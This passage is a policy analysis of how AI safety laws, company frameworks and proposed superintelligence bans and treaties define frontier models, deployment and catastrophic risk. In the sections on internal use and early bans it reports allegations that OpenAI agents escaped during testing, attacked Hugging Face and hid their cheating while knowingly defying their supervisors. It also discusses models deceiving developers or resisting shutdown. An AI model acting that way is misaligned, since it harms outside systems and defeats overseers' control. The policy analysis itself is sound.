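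Neither has become law, and President Trump opposes federal legislation. At the end of September 2026 he instead announced a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, under which companies promise internal controls and independent audits. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* lists six signatories: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Naming companies makes clear who is bound, but it leaves out everyone else, including Microsoft and the Chinese developers that the Center for American Progress counts among those building frontier models.

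### Who makes the comparison

*What Are Frontier AI Models*, from the centrist think tank Third Way, argues that the technically correct definition of a frontier model is not the most pressing policy question. That is fair if the dispute is only about terminology, but the choice between "exceeds" and "matches or exceeds" determines whether a model like E gets any safety testing.

Relative definitions have advantages. The July 2023 wording still covers only the strongest new models, whereas the EU's fixed threshold covers more models every year. A relative definition also needs no separate revenue test to exempt small developers, since a company well behind the leaders has no models in scope. And it focuses testing where uncertainty is greatest, because a model that scores 101 is less likely to surprise testers who have already examined another with that score.

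This last argument holds only if the second model is as well guarded as the first. Suppose D's developer blocks requests for help with cyberattacks, while E's developer publishes the weights with no such protection. Attackers could then get help from E that they could not get from D, for example in attacking a hospital's computers, even though E scores no higher.

Another weakness is that the developer controls most of the comparison that decides whether its model counts as frontier. It picks the benchmarks, judges how close a score must be to count as a match, chooses its release date, and alone knows what it has not released. For GPT-4.1, a single sentence from an OpenAI spokesperson settled the question. Nothing suggests that OpenAI misrepresented the model, but no outside body had the job of checking.

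The Forum's 12-month rule takes away much of that control. Anyone can test models that have been on sale for a year, and a developer cannot change the comparison by holding back a better model or waiting for a rival to go first. But progress is fast enough that many new models beat everything a year old. In the example, the rule covers all five releases, including A, which scores 11 points below the best. A small developer would lose most of the protection a relative definition was supposed to give it, and would need a separate exemption.

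## Deployment, release and catastrophic risk

A developer may accept that it has a frontier model but have no obligations yet under a safety commitment. Most commitments take effect when a particular event occurs, such as the model's deployment, and many concern only harms above a certain size. If drafters define the event or the harm narrowly, a commitment can cover the right models but seldom require anything of their developers.

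### When a model counts as deployed

A new model usually reaches users in stages:

- *Internal use*: the developer's own staff and software agents work with the model, before or without its release.
- *Preview*: outsiders use a version that the developer calls unfinished. Some previews go to a few partners, others to anyone with an account.
- *General release*, or general availability: the developer offers the model as a finished product.

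Definitions of "deployment" vary. California's SB 53 uses a fairly wide one, under which a developer deploys a model by making it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. This covers previews but not internal use. The act also excludes access given "for the primary purpose of developing or evaluating" the model, so giving outside testers access does not trigger the duties that come with deployment.

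### Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 as an "experimental" release. Paying subscribers and developers got it first, and within a week Google was offering it to all users of its Gemini app. The model immediately ranked first on LMArena, a ranking based on users' votes, so Google could hardly have argued that it was not a frontier model. Google's 2023 White House commitments called for reports on safety tests, but Google published no model card, the document that reports a model's safety tests.

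Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, told TechCrunch that the card was missing because the release was experimental, and that Google uses such releases to gather feedback before a production launch. She said the company had already tested the model for safety and would publish the card when the model became generally available.

Google published a six-page card on 16 April, 22 days after the release, and outside experts said it had too little detail to judge the model's risks. Google made the model generally available on 17 June, so the public would have used it for 84 days without a card if the company had kept to Doshi's timetable. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking the Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was meeting its commitments and that outside testers, including the UK government's, had examined the model.

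The risk of misuse depends on who can use a model, and by April 2025 almost anyone could use Google's preview model. A preview model may change, which would soon make a report on it out of date, but Google could have published an early model card and revised it.

SB 53 would probably have covered this release, although the exclusion for development and evaluation leaves some room for dispute. Google said it released the model to collect feedback and improve it, which sounds like development. But subscribers were paying for a product, and few of them thought of themselves as testers.

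### Internal use

The table compares how five texts treat models that stay inside the company. The companies revise their frameworks often, so each entry has a date.

| Text | Main trigger | Internal use |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Deployment of a model with "High" capability | Covers significant internal agents that substantially raise the capability frontier; "Critical" models need safeguards during development |
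| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) | External launch of a model that has reached a critical capability level | Adds safety reviews before large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (February 2026) | Periodic public risk reports | Reports also cover internal models that pose significant additional risk |
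| California's SB 53 | Deployment to a third party | Large developers must plan for internal risks and send the state summaries of their assessments |
| EU code of practice (July 2025) | Placing a model on the EU market | Lighter tests during development, but a model that never reaches the market may be exempt |

Every text in the table covers internal use to some extent, but usually less than release. Under SB 53, a large developer must publish a report when it deploys a new frontier model. For internal use, it must send summaries of its risk assessments to the state's emergency services office every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, and these summaries are exempt from public records requests. The developer must also review its safeguards before using a model "extensively" inside the company, but the act does not define "extensively".

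Recital 97 of the EU AI Act exempts a provider from the duties for its own model only if the provider uses the model for purely internal processes, those processes are not essential to a product or service for others, and the use does not affect people's rights.

The gap between internal use and release matters more now because developers may stop releasing their strongest models. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that staff at both companies are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. More than two dozen people familiar with the debates said unreleased models were far more powerful than the public ones and hard or impossible to contain in internal tests. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility starts in training.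 OpenAI's spokesperson pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

A safety measure could thus remove a model from the rules that depend on release. Some insiders would keep the models inside the company while selling products built on them. Under SB 53, the developer has deployed a model if customers use it through such a product. But if the company sells only results, such as a drug candidate or a mathematical proof, no third party uses the model, and the company may never have to publish a report. The EU exemption handles this case better, because it excludes models that are essential to a service for others.

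Internal use can also harm outsiders directly. In November 2026 California's attorney general sued OpenAI over an attack on Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. The state's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that in July hundreds of agents running on experimental OpenAI models reached the public internet and attacked the platform for about two and a half days. It also alleges that during training and experiments OpenAI leaves out or removes the safeguards it uses in its public models, and that the company admitted losing control of agents over 80 times during testing. No court has yet tested these allegations. If they are true, the dangerous period came before anything that SB 53 calls deployment.

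### Catastrophic risk in SB 53

SB 53 also limits the harms it addresses. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's development, storage, use or deployment of a frontier model will materially contribute to one of two outcomes:

- death or serious injury of more than 50 people;
- more than $1 billion in damage to, or loss of, property.

This definition covers a broad range of events, since "development" and "use" include models that nobody outside the developer has used. It covers a narrower range of harms, because the deaths or losses must arise from a single incident in which the model does one of three things: gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carries out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human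 did it; or evades the control of its developer or user.

Suppose a model can run fraud schemes by itself, and its developer expects it to commit 100 separate thefts of $50 million each. The losses would total $5 billion, but they would not be a catastrophic risk under the act because no single incident exceeds $1 billion, even though a small chance of one $1.1 billion theft could be.

The cyberattack clause has a larger gap. It covers only attacks that a model carries out with no meaningful human oversight, so it would not cover a $2 billion attack on a payment network if a criminal directed the model step by step. The act counts expert-level help with biological weapons whether or not a human is involved, and the drafters could have used the same wording for cyberattacks.

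Three exceptions follow. The act excludes:

- information that is publicly accessible in a substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model;
- lawful activity of the federal government;
- harm from a model combined with other software, if the model did not materially contribute to it.

The words "other than a foundation model" prevent a developer from excusing its chatbot's instructions by pointing to a rival chatbot that gives the same ones. The second exception matters more because it excludes lawful military use, including any autonomous weapon that the Pentagon approves.

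Developers must report "critical safety incidents" to the state, but the harm test is again demanding. Loss of control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Nobody is known to have been hurt in the Hugging Face attack, so OpenAI would have had no duty to report it on that ground. A separate ground covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour and demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that in August OpenAI asked for a stronger version of a law it had once opposed.

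Other laws already cover fraud and ordinary accidents, and a duty to assess every possible harm from a general-purpose model would be endless. This justifies a high threshold for the harms developers must plan against, but not waiting for an injury before requiring a report, because an escape that hurts nobody can be a warning of a later one that does.

### Capability thresholds in company frameworks

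Company frameworks mostly set thresholds by what a model can do, not by predicted casualties. Under OpenAI's framework, a model has High cyber capability if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations. It can do so by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in practice. For biology, the test is whether the model gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats. Anthropic has used a similar test: whether a model significantly helps people with basic technical training make and use biological weapons. A model meets Google DeepMind's thresholds if it gives attackers enough help to add expected harm on a severe scale.

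OpenAI's cyber threshold covers attacks directed by a human, which SB 53 leaves out. But OpenAI's framework concerns only "severe harm", defined as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A $2 billion attack would fall far short of this, though OpenAI would still have to apply safeguards if its model reached the capability threshold.

SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it, so each company writes much of the standard by which the state can judge it. A company can also change its framework if it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days of the change.

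### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, on 5 February 2026, five weeks after SB 53 took effect. It was the first model the company treated as High for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports that the model passed the thresholds on all three of the company's hacking evaluations. OpenAI had no definitive evidence of High capability, but took a precautionary approach because it could not rule it out.

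OpenAI's framework calls for two kinds of safeguard at this level. The first guards against people misusing the model, and OpenAI applied it. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes training the model to refuse clearly malicious requests and using classifiers to send suspicious traffic to the weaker GPT-5.2. The second guards against the model itself deceiving its developers, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI released the model without the second kind and so broke its own framework and SB 53.

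The Midas Project and OpenAI disagreed about when a model needs the second kind of safeguards. The Midas Project read the framework as requiring them whenever a model has High cyber capability. OpenAI replied that they are required only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the intent in the system card. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, answered that the documents did not look ambiguous to him.

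OpenAI's reading turns one condition into two that must both hold. This is defensible on risk grounds, since a model that is skilled at hacking but loses track of its task after an hour is less likely to escape or carry out a long sabotage. The timing is harder to defend, because OpenAI published the narrower reading alongside the model that the reading exempted, when it could have amended the framework beforehand.

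OpenAI also applied different standards of proof to the two conditions. It assumed the hacking capability because it could not rule it out, but it concluded from proxy tests and expert judgment that the model "did not demonstrate" long-range autonomy, while acknowledging that it had no definitive way to measure it. If it had treated autonomy the same way as hacking, it would have needed grounds to rule it out. The Midas Project doubted that it had any, since OpenAI's previous, weaker model already led benchmarks for completing tasks alone. The system card describes GPT-5.3-Codex as making "sustained, coherent progress across long horizons" in hacking challenges, though this falls short of proving autonomy in the framework's sense.

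The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation, and no public ruling on the allegation appears to have followed, so nobody with authority has settled which reading governs. In September the Midas Project made a new allegation, that OpenAI did not publish risk assessments it had committed to, including for loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*).

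### Anthropic's delay of November 2026

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive announced several limits on the company's own work, each of which applies to a different event (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*).

| Measure | What stops | What continues |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training of the next model | The start moves from November to January or later | Other research and development |
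| General release of new frontier models | New launches, until Anthropic improves the classifiers that detect misuse | Use of released models; access short of general release |
| Waiting period for models that advance the frontier | Use in capabilities research for the first 14 days after training | Other internal uses, and capabilities research with older models |

Amodei wrote that no security incident had prompted the pre-training delay, which was mainly meant to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights from theft. Anthropic may extend the delay in January if progress is too slow. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes him as saying that the company had also delayed the full internal deployment of one model while it strengthened monitoring.

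A six-week pause in pre-training would delay progress by much less than six weeks, because other research and development would continue. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Lifland, 2026) gives an estimate from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that the pause would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though the group thinks its model slightly understates the effect. The 14-day wait would have a larger effect if Anthropic kept it up throughout the period of rapid progress, delaying full automation of AI research by about two weeks. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's model and finds that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. During the wait, researchers would still work with the best model already in use, which is only slightly weaker than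 the new one.

These figures measure lost time, but Anthropic's stated aim was better security and alignment. Six weeks of work by staff moved from other teams could improve both, even if capabilities arrived almost on schedule. There is no public evidence yet of how much the work has improved either.

Whether the announcement is an example of narrowing depends on what one compares it with. CyberScoop opened its report by merging the pre-training delay with the pause on releases, and Fortune's headline described a pause on the release of the next model, so readers of either could expect more than Anthropic had promised. In his essay, however, Amodei names pre-training, gives the dates, and calls stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable". Like the 1963 test ban, the essay is open about what it leaves out, so the limits in themselves are not narrowing. Häggström (2026)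 still calls them too weak in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*.

The 14-day commitment is less clear. It applies to a model that "advances the frontier of capabilities" and to research "aimed at improving the capabilities" of future models. Anthropic decides whether a new model advances the frontier or only matches it, and whether an engineer who uses it to speed up training software is doing capabilities research. Outsiders could check some of those decisions, because Anthropic has given evaluators from METR and two other organisations access similar to its employees'.

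## Superintelligence in proposed bans and treaties

Anthropic's limits apply to models its staff know how to train. Other proposals would forbid *superintelligence*, AI that far surpasses people at almost every kind of thinking. Nobody has built such a system, so drafters cannot check a definition against an example. Some proposals describe the finished system, some list traits that might lead to it, and others limit the computation developers could use to build it.

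### Defining superintelligence by what it can do

The Future of Life Institute, an American campaign group, published the Statement on Superintelligence in October 2025. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it will be safe and the public strongly supports it. The AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed the statement, and Senate Legislative Counsel (2026) quoted the call in a draft bill to halt the construction of AI data centres. The statement's introduction describes superintelligence as systems that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks", but the call itself does not include this definition, so a text that quotes only the call leaves the term undefined.

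The words "all humans" and "essentially all" make the definition very hard to meet. If testers agreed on 1,000 cognitive tasks and a model beat the best person at 900 of them, it would probably not be superintelligent under this definition, even if the 900 included programming, biology and persuasion. A developer could therefore endorse the ban and keep building more capable models until one of them met the definition.

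The word "development" allows a stricter reading. The statement notes that many leading AI companies openly aim to build superintelligence, and a ban on developing it could cover work done with that aim, however weak the current models are. A company could avoid this purpose-based test by describing its goal differently.

A short public statement does not have to work as a statute, and its vagueness let people who disagree about where to draw the line sign the same text. That vagueness becomes a problem when legislators copy the description into law. In the UK, the campaign group ControlAI drafted a bill against "artificial superintelligence systems", though Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* notes that private members' bills of this kind rarely become law.

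S. 2938, an American bill from 2025, defines superintelligence by requiring several traits at once. According to congressdocket's summary, a system must combine long-term autonomous operation with superhuman cognitive performance, so a model that outperforms humans cognitively but works only when prompted would not qualify. The definition does less damage than it would in a ban, because the bill's main tool is a government testing programme. The bill's duties depend on a separate threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Under the text on congress.wiki, the programme would help Congress judge whether AI systems could reach superintelligence.

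### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026. Its definition of superintelligence seems to have narrowed in the three weeks before that. Their 3 September summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered any system that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. The introduced text covers a system that beats human performance in most domains or tasks, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026).

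The September 3 wording could make a model illegal if it equals people in many fields, but the later wording would not cover a model that only matches them. Neither version specifies which people a model should be compared with, and a model may beat the average adult at most written tasks long before it beats specialists.

A system also counts as superintelligent under the bill if it could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. This condition addresses the danger directly, but no laboratory can safely test for it. Evaluators could measure only component abilities, such as hacking or deception, and then argue about whether those abilities together meet the condition.

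The bill does not rely on this definition alone. It would immediately pause work on systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence has staff and rules. After that, companies would need a charter to build or sell advanced AI.

The bill also bans systems with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", which it defines as one that "could lead to" superintelligence. It lists six. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) and Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) between them identify five, which are the capacity to:

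- automate or greatly accelerate AI research and development;
- circumvent restrictions to hack into computers;
- "uplift" the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons;
- deceive humans;
- modify its own functions.

A system needs only one of the traits to qualify, so the definition is very broad. It applies to anyone who develops, possesses, funds or deploys such a system, including inside a company, which avoids the gap for internal use in California's SB 53. It also covers small models because it has no compute threshold.

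Reason, a libertarian magazine, objects that the bill would outlaw AI that companies already use. It quotes the sponsors' press release, where they said that today's models can hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI". The objection is largely correct. A program that bluffs at poker deceives humans, and so does almost any chatbot told to write a convincing phishing email. Because the ban extends to possession, a student who downloads an open model could violate it. Reason adds that the criminal penalties apply to both reckless and intentional violations. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports a maximum of 20 years in prison in some cases.

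The sponsors may want to cover some present systems, since they cite those systems' abilities as the reason to act. But Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI, and he looked forward to medical breakthroughs from the technology. Here the definition is broader than the headline, not narrower, because it covers software that people use at work as well as the future machine that the headline describes.

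### Recursive self-improvement

In November 2026 Casar proposed a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs and builds better AI. He told an interviewer that the bill would be an important priority for the new Congress and might attract Republicans. When asked how the ban would work, he pointed to the September bill. Reason found that the September bill uses the term only once and does not define it.

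A legislator could mean at least three different things by it:

| What the law forbids | Effect |
|---|---|
| Using AI to help with AI research | Covers every developer whose programmers use an AI assistant |
| Letting AI do most of the research under human direction | Depends on how a regulator measures "most" |
| Letting AI design and train its successors with no human involvement | Stops applying if an employee approves each new model |

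The last version repeats the problem of token human control over weapons, since a 20-second approval would be enough.

The September bill's wording, "automate or greatly accelerate", falls between the first two versions. Reason applies it to an estimate by the evaluation group METR that Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled in speed since an earlier period, mostly because of AI use in research. Whether doubling counts as "greatly" is debatable. But as Reason points out, "automate" has no such qualifier, so a system that automates one routine step of an experiment could qualify.

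A law on recursive self-improvement (RSI) would still have an advantage over one based on a list of six traits, because it would not cover chatbots and poker programs. In *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance*, the Center for American Progress wants Congress to create a committee on automated AI research, where legislators could settle the definition of RSI.

### Treaties that cap computation

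*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that has long warned of human extinction from AI, contains a draft treaty. Its introduction describes superintelligence as AI "smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks", but the treaty's limits do not depend on anyone recognising such a system. They apply to the computation, chips and research that go into making one:

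- *Training*: no training run may exceed 10²⁴ FLOP, and developers must report runs above 10²² in advance.
- *Post-training*, meaning further training of an existing model: the limit is 10²³ FLOP.
- *Chips*: any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips must be in a declared facility that inspectors can monitor.
- *Research*: governments must forbid work that advances towards superintelligence, such as better training algorithms, and work that would make hidden training easier.

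The chip rule supports the training cap, because sixteen H100 chips running at half their peak speed would need about four years to perform 10²⁴ operations. A developer therefore could not quickly exceed the cap on an undeclared cluster. The post-training limit is less secure, because the same chips would perform 10²³ operations in about five months.

The cap is low by current standards. At the rental prices used earlier for compute thresholds in law, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP costs about $560,000. DeepSeek-V3, Kimi K2 and gpt-oss-120b each used at least three times as much compute, and they fall below the thresholds in European and American law. The treaty would let people keep using existing models, so its main drawback would be that nobody could train better ones.

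In 2025 Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, proposed a training cap of 10²⁷ FLOP, 1,000 times higher than the MIRI draft's. Training at that cap would cost about $560 million at the same prices. He also proposed limiting the running of a system to 10²⁰ operations a second, equivalent to about 100,000 H100 chips at peak speed. Very few organisations could approach either limit, so inspectors would have far fewer places to watch than under the MIRI draft, which would bind any organisation with about half a million dollars to spend.

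The higher cap also depends more on how fast training methods improve. If the compute needed for a given ability fell threefold a year, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would match today's run of 10²⁷ after about 6.3 years (log 1,000 ÷ log 3). The MIRI draft tries to prevent this by restricting research, which makes the cap last longer but requires defining the restricted research, the hardest definition in the treaty. Much of the mathematics that makes training more efficient is useful in other fields, and a researcher can do it without a large cluster. Inspectors would have to judge the purpose of each piece of work, as Anthropic must when it decides what counts as capabilities research.

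### Four systems under three definitions

The differences show up when the same systems go through each text. The first three systems are invented:

- *A frontier model*: a general-purpose model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which can do many programming and research tasks.
- *A small reasoning model*: 5 × 10²³ FLOP of pre-training, followed by 3 × 10²³ of reinforcement learning that made it good at finding security flaws and breaking into computers.
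- *An automated researcher*: software that directs many copies of an existing model to propose, run and assess AI experiments, without training the model further.
- *A protein-design model*: EvolutionaryScale's ESM3 (2024), which works only on proteins and took 1.07 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train.

| System | Statement on Superintelligence | Sanders and Casar's precursor traits | MIRI draft treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
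| Frontier model | Not covered | Covered: AI research, among others | New training covered, at 200 times the cap; existing models stay in use |
| Small reasoning model | Not covered | Covered: hacking | Covered: three times the post-training limit |
| Automated researcher | Not covered | Covered: AI research | Covered only by the research restrictions |
| Protein-design model | Not covered | Covered if it helps to design a toxin | Covered: 7 percent over the cap, unless exempt |

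The Statement's definition correctly leaves out the protein model, but it also leaves out the automated researcher, the system most likely to speed up progress towards superintelligence. A developer could run that system for years, and use its discoveries, without breaking the ban.

The precursor traits, by contrast, are too broad. They cover the automated researcher, but they may also cover the protein model. In 2022, scientists at a small American company showed that a narrow model can have a listed trait. They reversed the safety setting of their drug-discovery software so that it favoured toxic molecules, and in under six hours it generated 40,000 candidates, including the nerve agent VX. A ban on every model that can do this would cover much of computational drug research.

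The compute limits are the easiest of the three to apply, because inspectors only have to measure compute. The separate post-training limit matters for the small reasoning model, whose total of 8 × 10²³ FLOP is under the main cap. Neither the 10²⁵ pause in the Sanders-Casar bill nor Aguirre's cap would cover that model. But a protein model and a chatbot can use the same amount of compute, so the MIRI draft allows its governing body to make exceptions for fields such as medical technology. Compute limits also miss the automated researcher, which involves no training run, unless it uses enough chips to reach a limit like Aguirre's.

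### Whether a ban on the end point comes too late

People who favour early limits argue that a ban covering only finished superintelligence would fail even if every developer obeyed it. Their argument has four premises.

Developers learn what a model can do mostly by testing it after training, so they may discover that a system is banned only after they have built it. They can forecast some results from smaller training runs, but not every ability that matters.

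A dangerous system can do harm before anyone has classified it. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face escaped during a safety exercise and tried to hide their cheating, while acknowledging to one another that they were breaking their supervisors' instructions. Those agents were far from superintelligent, but the episode shows that tests can be dangerous and that models may conceal what evaluators are trying to measure.

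The most disputed premise is that progress will be fast in the last stage before superintelligence. If AI does more of the research, each generation may arrive sooner than the one before. METR's estimate supports some acceleration, but a doubled rate on well-specified tasks is far short of runaway progress, and work that is harder to specify may slow the rest. Even a doubling would matter for a ban. A regulator who needs a year to notice a dangerous trend, test it and stop it must draw the line a year's progress before the danger. If the pace then doubles, that line leaves only six months.

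Finally, they argue that nobody could reliably undo a mistake. Thieves can copy a model's weights, and a system more capable than its operators might resist being switched off. The Sanders-Casar proposal would require the destruction of any superintelligence, but that helps only if people still control the system. If they are right, even a small chance of accidentally building superintelligence is serious.

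Together these premises make a strong case for drawing a line somewhere before the end point, but they do not determine how far before it. The choice between 10²⁴ and 10²⁷ depends largely on the disputed premise about speed.

The main objection to early lines is that they ban useful systems. A cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would stop developers from training better general-purpose models, which might contribute to medicine or science. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of the AI industry, accepts that a pause of some years may be necessary and has called for a federal AI agency since 2023. But in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026), he opposes the bill as a permanent, unilateral ban that goes too far. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, which wants limits on advanced AI, also asked for a "more measured approach", according to Roll Call.

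*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* compares the stakes by asking how governments should respond if the chance of human extinction were "only" 10 percent. Taken literally, that is an expected loss of about 800 million lives, more than almost any delay in medicine could cause. Some of the bill's supporters inside AI companies think the risk is higher. Cappelletti quotes a Google DeepMind engineer, speaking for himself, who called an existential catastrophe the most likely outcome of the current path.

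The comparison works only if the ban lowers the risk. A ban in one country might move the work elsewhere, which is the concern behind Marcus's word "unilateral". To address this, the sponsors would also direct the United States to seek international agreements, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders. The MIRI draft depends on the United States and China leading a coalition, and neither has agreed to do so.

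Governments can relax an early limit that proves too strict, but they might be unable to recover from setting one too late. However, the MIRI draft could postpone superintelligence for decades, and the losses from banning useful models would grow over that time. Exceptions for narrow models would reduce those losses, but the treaty's governing body would then have to decide whether models count as narrow, including those like ESM3 that could help design both a medicine and a toxin.

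## Why parties choose narrow definitions

Nobody has seen a superintelligence, so a drafter who defines it badly may have guessed wrong. Other narrow definitions left out weapons and models that already existed, and critics often conclude that the sponsors wanted credit for a restriction without giving anything up. The wording alone cannot prove that motive.

### A test for strategic narrowing

The case that a party narrowed a definition on purpose rests on four premises:

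1. The party gained credit for endorsing a restriction.
2. Its definition leaves out what the party has or plans.
3. A broader, workable definition was available.
4. The party knew this.

China's 2018 definition of lethal autonomous weapons, which lists five features, fits fairly well with the idea that parties choose narrow definitions to gain credit without giving up their own weapons. China gained credit as the first permanent member of the Security Council to back a ban. Meanwhile, its air force was testing autonomous drone swarms, which the definition would leave out if an officer could recall them. A broader American definition had existed since 2012. The Chinese military's own dictionary also had a broad definition, but that shows only what the armed forces knew, and Kania warns that the military and the diplomats may have taken different approaches.

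The order of events is also ambiguous. China supported a binding protocol in December 2016, before it published the five features, so it did not first back a treaty in order to exploit them. But its April 2018 paper, which listed the features, did not mention that support, and China called for a ban within days of publishing it.

Kania gives two explanations for China's narrow definition. Chinese military doctrine treats law partly as a way to restrain an adversary, so China may have wanted to pressure democracies, whose publics care more about the issue. But Chinese commanders prize central control and hesitate to give even their own officers much freedom, so they may sincerely oppose weapons that nobody can recall. Either motive would produce the same definition, and only internal records could show which one mattered.

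In April 2025, OpenAI decided not to publish a system card for GPT-4.1, on the ground that it was not a frontier model. This is weak evidence that companies choose narrow definitions to exempt their own products. OpenAI had gained credit for its July 2023 promises to the White House, and their wording did not cover GPT-4.1. But OpenAI had agreed on that wording with the White House and six other companies 21 months before the model's release, so it cannot have designed the wording around GPT-4.1. The same wording did, however, exempt GPT-4, which OpenAI was selling when it made the promises.

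OpenAI knew a broader practice was workable because two months earlier it had published a system card for GPT-4.5, which it said was not a frontier model. This supports the third and fourth premises but weakens the conclusion, since a company determined to use the label to avoid reports would have withheld the GPT-4.5 card too. A rushed release would explain the missing card equally well.

Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion does not necessarily follow. A party may have sincere reasons for rejecting a broader definition, even if it knows that others consider that definition workable. So the argument also depends on ruling out other explanations.

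### Lobbying over general-purpose AI

Lobbying records can help with the fourth premise because they show which texts a company had seen and what it asked for. During 2022, EU legislators were considering whether the AI Act should treat general-purpose systems as "high-risk", a category with strict duties. That September, OpenAI sent officials a seven-page paper. *OpenAI Lobbied* (eDiscovery Today, 2023) quotes it as saying, "By itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system." Microsoft and Google had also argued that the strictest duties should fall on companies that apply AI to a high-risk use rather than those that build general-purpose systems.

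TIME made the paper public in June 2023 in *OpenAI Lobbied E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023), which contrasted it with OpenAI's public calls for stronger rules. OpenAI replied that policymakers had asked for its views and that it supported the EU's goal (PYMNTS, *OpenAI Lobbied for Amendments to EU’s AI Act*).

Here the company argued against the broader text, so it clearly knew of it. Its argument was reasonable, because the same model can write a birthday poem or rank job applicants, and only the second use threatens anyone's livelihood. But the firm ranking the applicants may know little about how the model works, while the company that trained it could test it once for everyone.

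By early 2023, both the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, had narrowed the definition of an AI system and postponed the question of general-purpose AI. Corporate Europe Observatory's *The lobbying ghost in the machine* (2023) attributes both decisions to industry pressure. The group campaigns against corporate lobbying, and its evidence is mostly that the outcome matched what companies wanted. The narrower definition also had a justification unrelated to lobbying, because the Commission's first draft would have covered almost all software.

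Governments may also seek a narrow scope on behalf of their own companies. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Big Tech lobbying should not derail the AI Act* (2023) reports that in late 2023 France, Germany and Italy blocked rules for foundation models, the large models on which other products are built. By its count, 86 percent of senior Commission officials' meetings on AI that year were with industry. This doesn't show how much influence industry had, but other groups had far fewer chances to object.

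After a 36-hour negotiation in December 2023, the EU AI Act's heavier duties applied only to models above a compute threshold, which only GPT-4 met at the time, according to Corporate Europe Observatory (2024). The companies did not get general-purpose AI excluded from the Act, which has a chapter on it, and more than 30 models had passed the threshold by mid-2025. The dispute then moved to the code of practice that explains the duties. Agence Europe's *Two NGOs denounce intensive lobbying by digital giants* describes a complaint by Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl that large technology companies had structural advantages from early in that process.

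### Depth and participation

States comply with most of their treaties and rarely punish one another for breaches, which led some scholars in the early 1990s to conclude that enforcement hardly matters. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) challenged this conclusion in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* with the example of a school board member who wants to cut music budgets. She counts wrong notes at concerts, finds no more of them in the district that cut its rehearsals, and concludes that rehearsals waste money. But the orchestras with fewer rehearsals may have switched to easier music, just as states may comply with treaties because the treaties require little of them.

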